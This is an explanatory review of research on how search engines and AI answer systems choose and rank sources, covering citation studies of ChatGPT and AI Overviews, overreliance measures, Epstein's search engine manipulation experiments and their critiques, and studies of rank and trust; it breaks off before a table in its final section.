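# How the ranking and choice of sources by search and AI systems affect user trust and overreliance

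## How search and answer systems choose what users see

A search engine finds web pages relevant to a question and ranks them. In chatbots with web access and the AI features of today's search engines, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) then writes a reply from the pages and usually links to a few of them. Either way, software picks a handful of documents out of billions, and the user sees only those. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments to find out how this selection affects people's opinions and how often it leads them to believe something false.

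A *retrieval system* is software that finds documents relevant to a query and ranks them. An *answer system* combines a retrieval system with a language model. An *AI summary* is an AI-written answer that appears above or among the links on a search results page, such as Google's AI Overviews. The documents, quotations and links behind such an answer are *system-chosen evidence* because the software, not the user, selected them.

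AI summaries are now an ordinary part of searching. In August 2026, 77% of US adults told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, that they come across them at least sometimes, according to Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*. For 59% it happens often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy points out that people may simply be noticing the summaries more. That can't be the whole story, though. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and again in 2025, and the share of US queries with an AI Overview went from 42% to 67%. (They drew the queries from nine datasets, so 67% is not the share of all American searches.)

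Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, a survey from February 2026, found that 60% of respondents said they ever read the summaries and 30% said they don't. Among people who have come across the summaries, 58% have at least some trust in the information but only 7% trust it a lot, according to the August survey as reprinted by Inland News Today (2026). People click on fewer links when a summary appears (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*), so for many searches the summary is most of what they get.

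### One question, from index to answer

Suppose a parent types "is the measles vaccine safe for children?"

Much of the selection happened before the parent searched. Google describes its search engine as working in three stages: programs called crawlers download pages, other software analyses them and stores the results in an index, and a third system answers queries from that index. Many pages drop out along the way because site owners block the crawlers, the pages sit behind a login, or Google leaves them out of the index. A good paediatric study behind a login may never become a candidate, and the parent would not learn from the results page that it exists. Pages can appear in Google's AI features only if their site is also included in a separate setting for generative AI, so a hospital's page could appear among the ordinary links but be missing from the summary above them.

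An answer system then usually rewrites the question, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the parent, it might search for "measles vaccine side effects toddlers". A search for side effects finds pages about side effects, so the rewriting already tilts the results. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the ChatGPT website each of 80 real user questions 20 times in each of two versions (the 5.3 and 5.5 "Instant" settings). In the runs where they could see the searches, ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, about two thirds of the runs searched only in English. The parent can't tell from the text of the answer which searches the system ran.

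The retrieval system then scores each candidate page on how well it fits the query. One classic method counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. A newer one turns the query and the page into long lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are, so that "jab" can match "vaccination". Commercial engines also use many other factors. Google says it uses hundreds, including the user's location, language and device, and denies taking payment for rank. Some systems also score how credible a source looks.

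Outsiders have trouble working out how these systems rank pages. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through its programming interface, which returns the list of pages the search found. Similarity of meaning correlated with a page's rank at only 0.20, and word overlap at 0.08. Most of the order came from signals the researchers could not observe. Users of an ordinary results page can at least see the order, but they can't see the scores, so they can't tell whether the gap between first and second place is small or large.

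In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages and cited three per question on average. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own list, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Jiang and colleagues found that citation rates fell much less with rank on the consumer website, where candidates beyond position 15 still had a 19% chance of citation in the 5.5 setting. Part of the difference may come from how citations are counted, because Jiang and colleagues also include supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a reference without necessarily displaying them. The studies also used different questions and models. Higher-ranked pages were more likely to be cited in both datasets, but the size of the effect is unsettled.

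The short list is also unstable. Of the candidate pages in the 5.5 setting, 44.5% appeared in just one of the 20 runs of the same question, and under 8% appeared in 14 or more. Two parents who ask the identical question on the same afternoon could easily get answers built from different pages without knowing it. They can't find out by searching Google either, because 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved in Chen and Koudas's test did not appear in Google's top 50 for any query behind the answer. A second search might still be a useful check because it brings up other pages, but it is less independent than it looks, since about half of ChatGPT's pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50.

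When the model writes its answer, it can draw on both the retrieved pages and patterns from its training, and both come out in the same confident prose. Sometimes there may be no retrieved pages. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models in spring 2025 and found no logged page visit behind 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's, though the logs may be incomplete. In Chen and Koudas's more recent data, when ChatGPT named a brand the user hadn't mentioned, no cited page named that brand 46% of the time. The share for medical claims about vaccines could be quite different. Still, the parent can't tell from the wording which sentences came from a health agency's page and which from the model's training.

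The order in which a model receives its sources can affect which ones it cites. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their positions. It cited the same source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. The model behind Gemini cited sources at nearly the same rate in every position (57–59%), so the effect depends on the model. When a parent asks an affected model about vaccine safety, the answer could omit a careful review because of its position in the list.

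Last, the system attaches links. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports fewer than ten distinct addresses in 80% of AI search responses. The number of consulted pages that get a link depends heavily on the product. In the spring 2025 logs, Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four, while Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. By summer 2026, Chen and Koudas found nearly the reverse, with Gemini linking ten pages per answer and Perplexity linking none in 96% of answers. The two studies used different questions and model versions, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that citation practices are design choices that can change quickly.

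Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews showed references in only 50% of answers about Covid, compared with 92% of answers to other queries. This was after the share of Covid queries that got an AI answer had risen from 1% to 66% in a year. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that a source link can be present and still fail to support the sentence next to it. Users have to open the page to check. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, recommends doing this because the summaries "can and will make mistakes". It also says that users can't turn the feature off, though they can switch to a links-only view after each search.

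### Trust, reliance and a worked example

*Trust* is a person's stated belief that a source or system is reliable, which researchers measure with questionnaires. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, which researchers usually measure by whether the person's final answer matches the system's. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway.

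*Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Automation bias*, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A parent who ignores a clinic's leaflet because an AI summary disagrees with it shows automation bias. Overreliance can also happen after careful checking. If all three pages cited in the summary repeat the same mistake, a parent who reads them all may still accept it.

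In this example, a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. User A accepts all of them. User B accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. User C also accepts 75 answers but picks them at random, so 60 are right and 15 wrong. We assume that users who reject a wrong answer find the right one, and that users who reject a right answer end up with a wrong one.

| | User A | User B | User C |
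|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Overreliance rate (wrong answers accepted, out of 20) | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 85% | 65% |

User B scores 85 by accepting 70 right answers and rejecting 15 wrong ones, five points more than user A, who believes everything. User C accepts as many answers as B but scores lower than A. Scepticism therefore helps only when the answers a user rejects are mostly wrong.

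Now suppose a new design makes B trust the system more, until B behaves like A. Accuracy drops from 85% to 80%, so the extra trust did harm. But run the same change on a better system, one that is right 95 times out of 100. If B keeps the old habits (accepting 87.5% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones), B's accuracy is 0.95 × 87.5% + 0.05 × 75%, or about 87%. Accepting everything gives 95%. The crossover comes when the system is right about 86% of the time. Above that, B would do better to stop second-guessing it, even though B's overreliance rate would shoot up to 100%. A rise in trust is therefore neither good nor bad news until someone checks how often the answers were right, and which ones people accepted. (The example is also kind to B, since in real life a person who rejects a wrong answer may well replace it with another wrong one.)

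Some researchers measure overreliance more strictly. They have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. A parent whose AI summary repeats a mistaken belief they already held would count as overreliant on the simpler measure but not on this one. Rates from studies that define overreliance differently therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

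### How the experiments work

In a fairly typical experiment, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 US adults online to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. They made sure that about 30% of the facts were wrong. They randomly assigned each person one kind of help: the full article, three retrieved paragraphs, or an explanation by a language model that they had told to justify the answer. People who choose to use AI explanations probably differ from people who don't. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between the groups, which isolates the effect of the help itself.

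The explanation group trusted the AI more than people with the full article did (5.4 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale) and accepted more of its answers (86.5% against 71.5%). Their overall accuracy was 80.8% against 85.7%, though the differences in accuracy across the three groups could be due to chance. A calculation like the one above gives the share of wrong answers each group accepted. Per 100 answers in the explanation group, right answers accepted plus wrong answers accepted make 86.5, and right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected make 80.8. Solving the two equations shows that this group accepted nearly all the right answers and roughly 60% of the wrong ones. The full-article group accepted about 26% of the wrong ones.

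Studies of search rankings use mock results pages that look like Google's. The researchers control the order of the results so that, for example, one group sees reassuring vaccine pages at the top and another sees alarming ones. In the more careful studies, they also preregister, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder to run many analyses and report only the one that gave the result they wanted.

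Results are then reported as effect sizes, either as a difference in percentage points or as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The gap in acceptance between Irons and colleagues' explanation and full-article groups was 1.34, which is very large by the standards of psychology. However, the participants were members of the public who spent about 17 minutes on articles about threatened animals. Studying novices is common in this field, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did so. A worried parent has more reason to check than these participants did, though perhaps less time.

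## Biased search rankings and undecided voters

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether changing only the order of search results could move votes. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Each experiment used *ranking bias*, which places documents favouring one view above those favouring another. In all five, voting preferences moved towards the favoured candidate, a shift the researchers called the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein has since argued that Google decides elections this way, but the evidence for that claim is much weaker than the laboratory evidence for the effect.

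### The 2015 experiments

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. The researchers used Australia's 2010 election, a close race between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, so participants were undecided mainly because they knew almost nothing about either candidate. On average, they rated their familiarity at 1.4 out of 10.

Participants read short biographies of both candidates, rated each candidate for overall impression, trust and liking, and chose whom they would vote for that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked much like Google. It offered 30 real search results on five pages, and each result opened a copy of a real web page. Three independent raters had scored which candidate each page favoured, and the researchers used these scores to build three orders. One ran from the pages most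 favourable to Gillard down to those most favourable to Abbott, one was the exact reverse, and one was mixed so that it favoured neither. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one order. Participants could open any page and stop when they liked, and then they answered the questions about the candidates again.

Finally, the researchers tested whether participants had noticed the bias. They asked whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants and invited them to explain. Asking about bias directly might have suggested it to them. Participants counted as aware only if they said yes and their comment included a phrase such as "biased" or "slanted".

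In the first experiment, 25% of the people who saw a biased order noticed the bias. In the second, the researchers disguised it by swapping the fourth result with the 27th, so that the first page contained one result for the other side, and 15% noticed. In the third, they swapped the third result with the 28th, and nobody noticed. People still moved towards the favoured candidate in both experiments, although in the third the final votes of the three groups no longer differed significantly. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people from all 50 US states, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. This time, 8.6% of those who saw a biased order noticed the bias.

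Everyone in an experiment could open the same 30 pages, but they didn't all read the same ones. The online participants searched for about five minutes on average, and most clicks went to results near the top. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, people who used an ordinary version of the mock engine opened about four results each. An experiment that lets people read freely can't separate two possible explanations for a change in belief. One is an *order effect*, caused by the position of documents when people see the same documents. The other is an *exposure effect*, caused by which documents a person reads and how many favour each view.

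### What the percentages mean

Epstein and Robertson measured the shift with a figure they call vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the candidate their search ranking favours. If *x* people in the biased groups would vote for that candidate before searching and *x′* would do so afterwards, then VMP = (*x′* − *x*) / *x*. For example, if 50 people in 100 support the candidate before the search and 60 do afterwards, VMP is 10/50, or 20%, although support rose by only 10 percentage points.

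The vote counts in the paper make it possible to put both figures side by side.

| Experiment | People who saw a biased order | Supporters before | Supporters after | VMP | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, heavier disguise | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
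| US online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

A rise of 18.6 points after five minutes of reading is still large, but VMP is easy to misread. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper in the same series, loosely summarizes the 2015 experiments as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". None of the five experiments produced a net shift of 80% of the participants, and the one held during a live campaign produced a net shift of 3.6%.

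The 80% comes from a subgroup, the moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. The published margin of error (62.5% to 97.5%) implies that only about 20 of them supported the favoured candidate beforehand, and about 36 afterwards. The researchers had looked at many overlapping subgroups. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, compares this to rolling a die until a run of sixes turns up. (Zweig places the 80% in the Indian experiment, which is a mistake, but the objection stands.)

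Zweig also objects that the researchers left the neutral group out of the calculation. In the US online experiment, Gillard gained 6.3 points among people who saw the mixed order, perhaps because the pages made her look better overall. This shift raised her gain to 24.6 points in the group whose ranking favoured her and reduced Abbott's to 12.6 points in the group whose ranking favoured him. Correcting for it gives 18.3 points for Gillard and 18.9 for Abbott. The overall result, the average of the two gains, is 18.6 points with or without the correction.

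### India, 2014

People's opinions of unfamiliar candidates from an old election on another continent are among the easiest to change. Epstein and Robertson saw this problem, so for their fifth experiment they recruited 2,150 English-speaking Indians who had not yet voted in that spring's national election. Each person saw a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These participants knew the candidates well (they rated their familiarity between 7.7 and 8.5), and the campaign was under way. Only 0.5% showed awareness of the bias.

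The effect persisted, but in percentage points it was about a fifth as large as in the US online experiment. Prior knowledge probably explains part of the drop. In the US experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the Australian candidates and 19.3% among those who claimed to know them well. The pages may also have been less persuasive, since the researchers chose them with a self-described "limited understanding" of Indian politics. Partway through, they hired a local consultant and adjusted the rankings. VMP then rose from 9.5% to 12.3%, but the difference could be due to chance.

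The researchers also report a higher figure, 19.8%, after removing 56 people with "oppositional" responses. During the search, 133 people moved to the favoured candidate and 56 moved away, a net gain of 77, so removing the 56 deletes all the losses. The researchers argue that a search company could learn who reacts badly to a biased ranking and avoid showing it to them. But they identified these 56 people from their answers after the search, which no company would have in advance. The 10.6% is therefore the fairer number. Zweig prefers to express it as 2 to 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate, and considers even that important in close elections, which American ones often are.

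### Warnings and alternating results

Two years later, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment and tried to weaken the effect. They recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries, 86% of them in the United States. The experiment used the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband and ran in the last days of the campaign. A third of the participants saw the results with no warning. Another third saw a banner with a caution symbol and a warning that the rankings favoured a named candidate. The rest saw the banner plus a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

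Without a warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. Each row of the table combines the two groups that saw biased rankings, for a total of 800 people.

| Warning | VMP | Share of the effect left | Moved to the favoured candidate | Moved away | Net rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 100% | 182 | 29 | 19.1 |
| Banner | 22.1% | 57% | 120 | 32 | 11.0 |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 35% | 102 | 50 | 6.5 |

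Stating plainly that the results were biased, and naming the candidate they favoured, left more than half of the effect in place. The labels reduced the effect further, apparently because they changed what people read. Clicks and reading time jumped at the 16th result, where the labels switched from one candidate to the other. Vaguer warnings may be even less effective. In a vaccination experiment by Ludolph and colleagues, cited by Epstein and colleagues, a general notice about misleading information had little or no effect unless it came with understandable facts.

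The warnings also showed that the test of awareness probably missed some people who knew about the bias. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw a banner later mentioned bias, even though the banner had told them about it. Some presumably didn't mention it because it didn't bother them. The very low awareness figures from 2015 are therefore poor evidence that people could not see the bias, and the researchers treat the measure as a lower bound.

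Noticing the bias unaided didn't protect people either. In the group without warnings, VMP was 67.9% among those who noticed and 36.8% among the rest. The researchers suggest that people take a lopsided ranking as an endorsement, reasoning that a candidate must be good if even the search engine favours them. That is possible, but people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who did may have read more of the biased results or taken the task more seriously.

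Alternating the results, with one page favoring Cameron and the next favoring Miliband, removed the effect. Of the 400 people who saw this order without a warning, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, which nearly cancels out. The total of 91 is not much lower than the 106 and 105 who switched in the two groups of 400 with biased rankings. People changed their minds about as often whatever the order, and the ranking mostly determined whom they switched to. This makes sense for voters with weak preferences, who were likely to be swayed by whatever they read next.

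However, alternating between sides is hard to make a general rule, because someone has to decide which side each page is on and how many sides should be included. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, accept that an equal-time rule would make ordinary search results "worthless", since people use search engines to find the best pages first. They suggest a possible exception for political candidates.

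### Other topics and other researchers

Epstein and Li mainly wanted to see whether the effect extends beyond elections. They used the same procedure in three experiments with 1,137 Americans. The first topic was whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, the second was the same question about fracking (a way of extracting oil and gas), and the third was whether people are born gay or choose to be. The researchers excluded anyone who reported strong beliefs on the topic.

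The number of people who chose the favoured view grew by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation. In percentage points, the rises were 12.6, 14.7 and 9.5. The shift was smallest on the topic participants said they knew most about, which is consistent with the earlier experiments, but three topics are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers did not disguise the bias this time, and between 29% and 50% of participants noticed it. The paper appeared in 2024, but the data date from March 2016, long before AI was an everyday subject, and people may now have firmer views about it.

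Most of this work comes from one research group. Epstein and Li write that others have "partially or fully replicated" the effect many times, but Epstein is the first author of eight of the 15 works they cite. Several of the 15 did not repeat the experiment. One of Epstein's own is about people's willingness to disclose personal information, and another is about targeted messages on Twitter. The vaccination study by Ludolph and colleagues, also on the list, showed the search results in random order, so it could not have tested ranking bias. Pogacar and colleagues ran a more similar experiment, on how search results can help or harm people's decisions about medical treatments. In one of the independent works, a preregistered study that compared the effects of order and exposure, attitudes changed no more under heavily biased rankings than under less biased ones.

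The group's own repeats agree with one another. For example, the condition without an answer box in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* gave a VMP of 44.1%. The 2017 team also included three researchers from Northeastern University and published its code and data. In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung expected to find noise in the original paper but counted 60 comparisons that all went in the predicted direction. They called the consistency "stunning" and accepted that the effect was real within the experiment. An outside team that repeated the election experiment exactly, with new pages and candidates, would still add more than another study from the same institute.

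### Could it decide an election?

Epstein and Robertson estimate the effect on elections with the formula *W* = *i* × *u* × VMP, where *W* is the largest winning margin that biased rankings could control, *i* is the share of voters who are online, and *u* is the share of online voters who are undecided. For example, if 800 of 1,000 voters are online and 80 of those are undecided, with 40 leaning each way, a VMP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's 40 votes to 50. If the other 920 voters are evenly split, that candidate wins by 510 to 490, a margin of 2%, which matches the formula's result of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02.

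The formula's arithmetic works, because VMP averages two opposite manipulations rather than adding them together, and every voter who switches widens the margin by two votes. Zweig rejects the formula because VMP combines the two manipulations, while a real search engine would favour only one candidate. The version for three candidates contains a slip. The researchers say that *W* falls to 75% of its value when three candidates are level, but they assume that half of the undecided voters already lean towards the favoured one. If a third do, *W* falls to 50%.

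The inputs to the formula are a bigger problem. Epstein and Robertson note that nearly a quarter of national elections have margins under 3%. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, overturning a 3% margin takes a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 37.5%. That is close to the VMP measured when Americans chose between two Australian candidates they had barely heard of. The 10.6% VMP measured in India would overturn a margin of only 0.85%, and less in a three-way race. Both calculations assume that all undecided voters who are online look up the candidates and react like the participants. *Can Search Results Swing an Election?*, a Brookings commentary on the Indian results, points out that many voters don't research candidates on search engines.

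Gelman and Fung object more fundamentally that participants could reasonably have thought they were supposed to update, since they gave an opinion, read what the researchers handed them, and gave their opinion again minutes later. Their second answers may partly reflect what they had just read. The rankings were also far more lopsided than a typical results page, and the experiment left out competing influences such as campaigns, newspapers and relatives. Participants couldn't choose their own search terms either, because the mock engine had a fixed query. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found across 21 studies that people's existing beliefs shape the terms they type, and that the resulting narrow results limit how much they change their minds. A voter who already leans one way may therefore never see the ranking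 that would have pushed them the other way.

Epstein and his colleagues have answered some of these objections. They concede that the effect might fade within hours, but argue that a real voter would see biased results repeatedly during a campaign, which should make it stronger. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper, reports increasingly large shifts with repeated exposure, though again on simulated platforms. Epstein's group also argues that a candidate can answer a rival's advertisement but cannot answer a dominant search engine. They defend studying only undecided people because those are the voters who matter in a close race, and a search company has the data to find them.

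These are fair points about what a company could attempt, but they don't establish how large the effect would be, and the researchers' own statements about its size conflict. In 2017, Epstein and colleagues wrote that readers should treat their results as "an upper-bound", because they had shown the most biased pages they could find to people with weak opinions. Yet in a 2015 article for Politico, which Gelman and Fung quote, Epstein wrote that repeated exposure would "undoubtedly" have a larger impact than the laboratory results, and that Google had the power to flip more than a quarter of the world's national elections. In a later article for ProMarket, he wrote that Google "has likely been" using this power, at least in effect, for several years.

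The most specific of these claims comes from *America’s Digital Shield*, Epstein's (2023) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, which stated that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in the 2016 US election. According to The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump’s New Voter Fraud Claim*, the number came from a sample of 95 voters and a formula based on the 2015 research. AlterNet's *Here's the bizarre truth behind the study Trump is using to claim* (2019) quotes the political scientist Michael McDonald, who doubted that the 2015 results apply to American elections, where voters have party loyalties and plenty of other information. The Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress the company had looked into Epstein's findings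 and considered the method flawed. Google is not a neutral judge, but McDonald's objection fits the Indian experiment, where the effect was much smaller among people who knew the candidates.

Epstein has responded by collecting more data on what Google shows people. By late 2023, his institute was recording search results and other content from the computers of more than 13,000 registered voters. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these records could show whether rankings lean towards one candidate, but not how many of those voters would have voted differently if the results had been in another order. No experiment has yet measured that in a real election.

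## Whether a high rank makes people trust a result

A common explanation for these shifts is that people trust a page more because Google ranked it highly. Another possibility is that trust plays little part, and people learn mostly from the top results because they stop reading after the first few. If a high rank does increase trust, it might help to tell users that the first result is no more reliable than the fifth. But if rank mainly affects what people read, that advice would do little, and the mix of pages near the top would matter more.

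### Inferring trust from clicks

The credibility explanation draws heavily on eye-tracking research. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they answered ten questions with Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Google's first result may simply have been better most of the time, so the researchers secretly varied the order of results for a second group. Some of these students saw Google's own order, some the top two results swapped, and some the whole list reversed. Separate judges decided which results looked more relevant.

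The first position had an advantage even when the better result was in second place. Students chose the first result 34 times out of 36 when the judges preferred it, and 15 times out of 24 when the judges preferred the second. These totals combine the published counts for the normal and swapped orders, leaving out cases where students clicked both of the top two results or neither.

The researchers called this "trust bias" and concluded that users have substantial trust in the search engine, but they never asked anyone about trust. Students in a hurry who clicked the first result that looked good enough would have produced the same pattern. The researchers also used "trust" to mean a belief that Google puts the most relevant page first, not that the page is accurate. Only 22 students took part in this phase.

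In the 2007 paper *In Google we trust*, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, largely the same team, also inferred trust from students' preference for higher links. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated that experiment with 25 German students and got a different result. Position still affected where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had by far the larger effect on what they clicked. When the results were shown in reverse order, about half the students clicked Google's original first result at the bottom of the page. However, most of these students were taking library and information courses or similar ones. They also rated relevance after finishing each task, when they may already have known which page held the answer.

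A low rank can hurt people's searches even if they don't take it as a sign of poor quality. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the first results page.

### Asking people directly

Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, measured clicks and trust separately. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2022 with 3,196 US adults. Each participant saw a mock results page with a question about Covid-19 and ten links in random order, with no AI summary. Some participants saw only accurate results, while others saw a false result in one of the top three places.

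Participants first clicked the one result they would choose to answer the question. The page then reappeared with one result highlighted in red and the others greyed out, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the highlighted result was trustworthy. (The later experiments asked whether the information came from a trustworthy source.) The highlighted result was not always the one they had clicked. It stayed in its place on the page, so participants could see its rank. In an earlier study of credibility ratings, Haas and Unkel showed each result by itself, so their participants couldn't take rank into account.

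| Experiment | People | Sources and questions | Fall in the odds of a click per place | Average trust in accurate results | How much lower people rated false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 998 | Original sources, vaccine safety for children | 16% | 3.41 | 1.70 |
| April 2022 | 998 | Unfamiliar sources, same questions | 15% | 2.81 | 0.91 |
| August 2022 | 1,200 | Unfamiliar sources, questions without a medical consensus | 17% | 2.55 | 0.73 |

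People clicked higher results more, as in the older studies. The odds of a click fell 16% with each step down the ranking, so the tenth result would have about a fifth of the odds of the first. But trust did not fall with rank in any of the experiments. Participants didn't rate higher results as more relevant either, which counts against the idea that they click top results because they expect Google to put the best match there. The researchers think convenience is a likelier reason.

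The analysis compared clicked results only with other clicked results, and unclicked only with unclicked, which could hide a small effect of rank. People trusted a result more if they had clicked it (by 0.71 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment), and they clicked more at the top, so the average top result should still be trusted slightly more. In the first experiment, 22% of people clicked an accurate result when it came first, and the fall in the odds implies that between 5% and 6% would click it in tenth place. Multiplying the difference by 0.71 gives first place an advantage of about 0.12 points over tenth. Even that may overstate the effect of rank on trust, because some people probably rated a result highly to justify having clicked it.

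People rarely clicked or trusted false results, wherever they appeared on the page. Only 2.6% of the people who saw one clicked it, and across the three experiments people rated false results 1.56 points below accurate ones. A false result did not detectably reduce clicks on the accurate results below it, or trust in them, compared with pages that had no false result. The gap in trust between accurate and false results shrank from one experiment to the next, apparently because trust in the accurate results fell. Subtracting the gap from the average puts trust in false results between 1.7 and 1.9 in every experiment, close to the bottom of the scale.

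These falsehoods were easy to spot, though. For the first two experiments, the researchers chose the social media posts that people in a pretest had most often flagged as false. For the third they wrote their own, with claims such as "Covid is a hoax". The participants were also younger and more liberal than the US population, and in the first experiment 85% of them supported vaccination. People might well trust a subtler error more if it ranked first, such as an outdated dose on a professional-looking page.

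Google's judgement may still affect trust even if people trust every result on the page equally. In the first experiment, 78% of the people who saw Google's name said they trusted the search engine, and they may have extended that trust equally to all ten results. They never saw a second page, so the experiments can't show whether a place on the first page adds credibility.

### A warning that lowered trust in accurate results

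In the third experiment, some participants saw a warning banner above the results. One version copied a real Google notice saying that the results were changing quickly. The researchers wrote the other version, which said that the sources' reputations were unknown. Both also said that reliable sources can take time to appear.

Google's wording had no detectable effect on trust. The warning about reputations lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. It may have lowered trust in false results too, but too few people rated those to tell, and the ratings had little room to fall.

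Williams-Ceci and colleagues describe this as a possible backfire, though it was also a reasonable response. The researchers had attached obscure website names to the results, so the banner was more or less true, but it did not help participants tell good results from bad ones. The labels in Epstein and colleagues' 2017 experiment were more useful because they showed which candidate each result favoured.

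The one possible benefit of the reputation banner was that people seemed to rely on rank a little less than they did with Google's banner. The odds of a click fell by 14% for each place down the list with the reputation banner, compared with 21% with Google's. But neither figure differed reliably from the 17% without a banner, and the finding depended on which statistical analysis the researchers used.

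### The same ten pages in a different order

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ranking changes people's opinions about a topic, rather than their trust in a result, when the page as a whole is balanced. The paper cites the 2005 click study as evidence that users trust higher-ranked results more, which shows how an inference from clicks can come to be accepted as fact.

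The study analysed responses from 364 people with mild opinions on one of five questions: whether social networking sites are good for society, whether zoos should exist, whether cell phone radiation is safe, whether bottled water should be banned, and whether obesity is a disease. Everyone saw ten real search results, five on each side, and only the order varied. Under "extreme" bias, all five results for one side came first. Under "little" bias, the two sides were well mixed, and "moderate" bias fell in between. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the results and could open any pages they liked.

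The study aimed to separate an order effect, which comes from a result's position, from an exposure effect, which comes from what people read. If position alone changes minds, the lopsided lists should have changed opinions more than the mixed ones.

On the main test, the average shift in participants' opinions did not differ significantly between the three levels of bias, although 70% of participants shifted by at least one point on a seven-point scale. In a Bayesian test, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Participants also rated the lopsided lists as no less diverse than the mixed ones.

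A weakness of this test is that it measured the size of each shift but ignored its direction. Suppose a mixed list moves half of its readers up one point and the other half down one point, while a lopsided list moves everyone up one point. The average size is one point for both, even though the lopsided list was more persuasive. The researchers ignored direction because half of their lists favoured each side, so the shifts could have cancelled out. They could have avoided the cancelling by measuring movement towards the side each list favoured.

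They did report the directions in a follow-up analysis. In the table, a positive change means people became more supportive of the statement.

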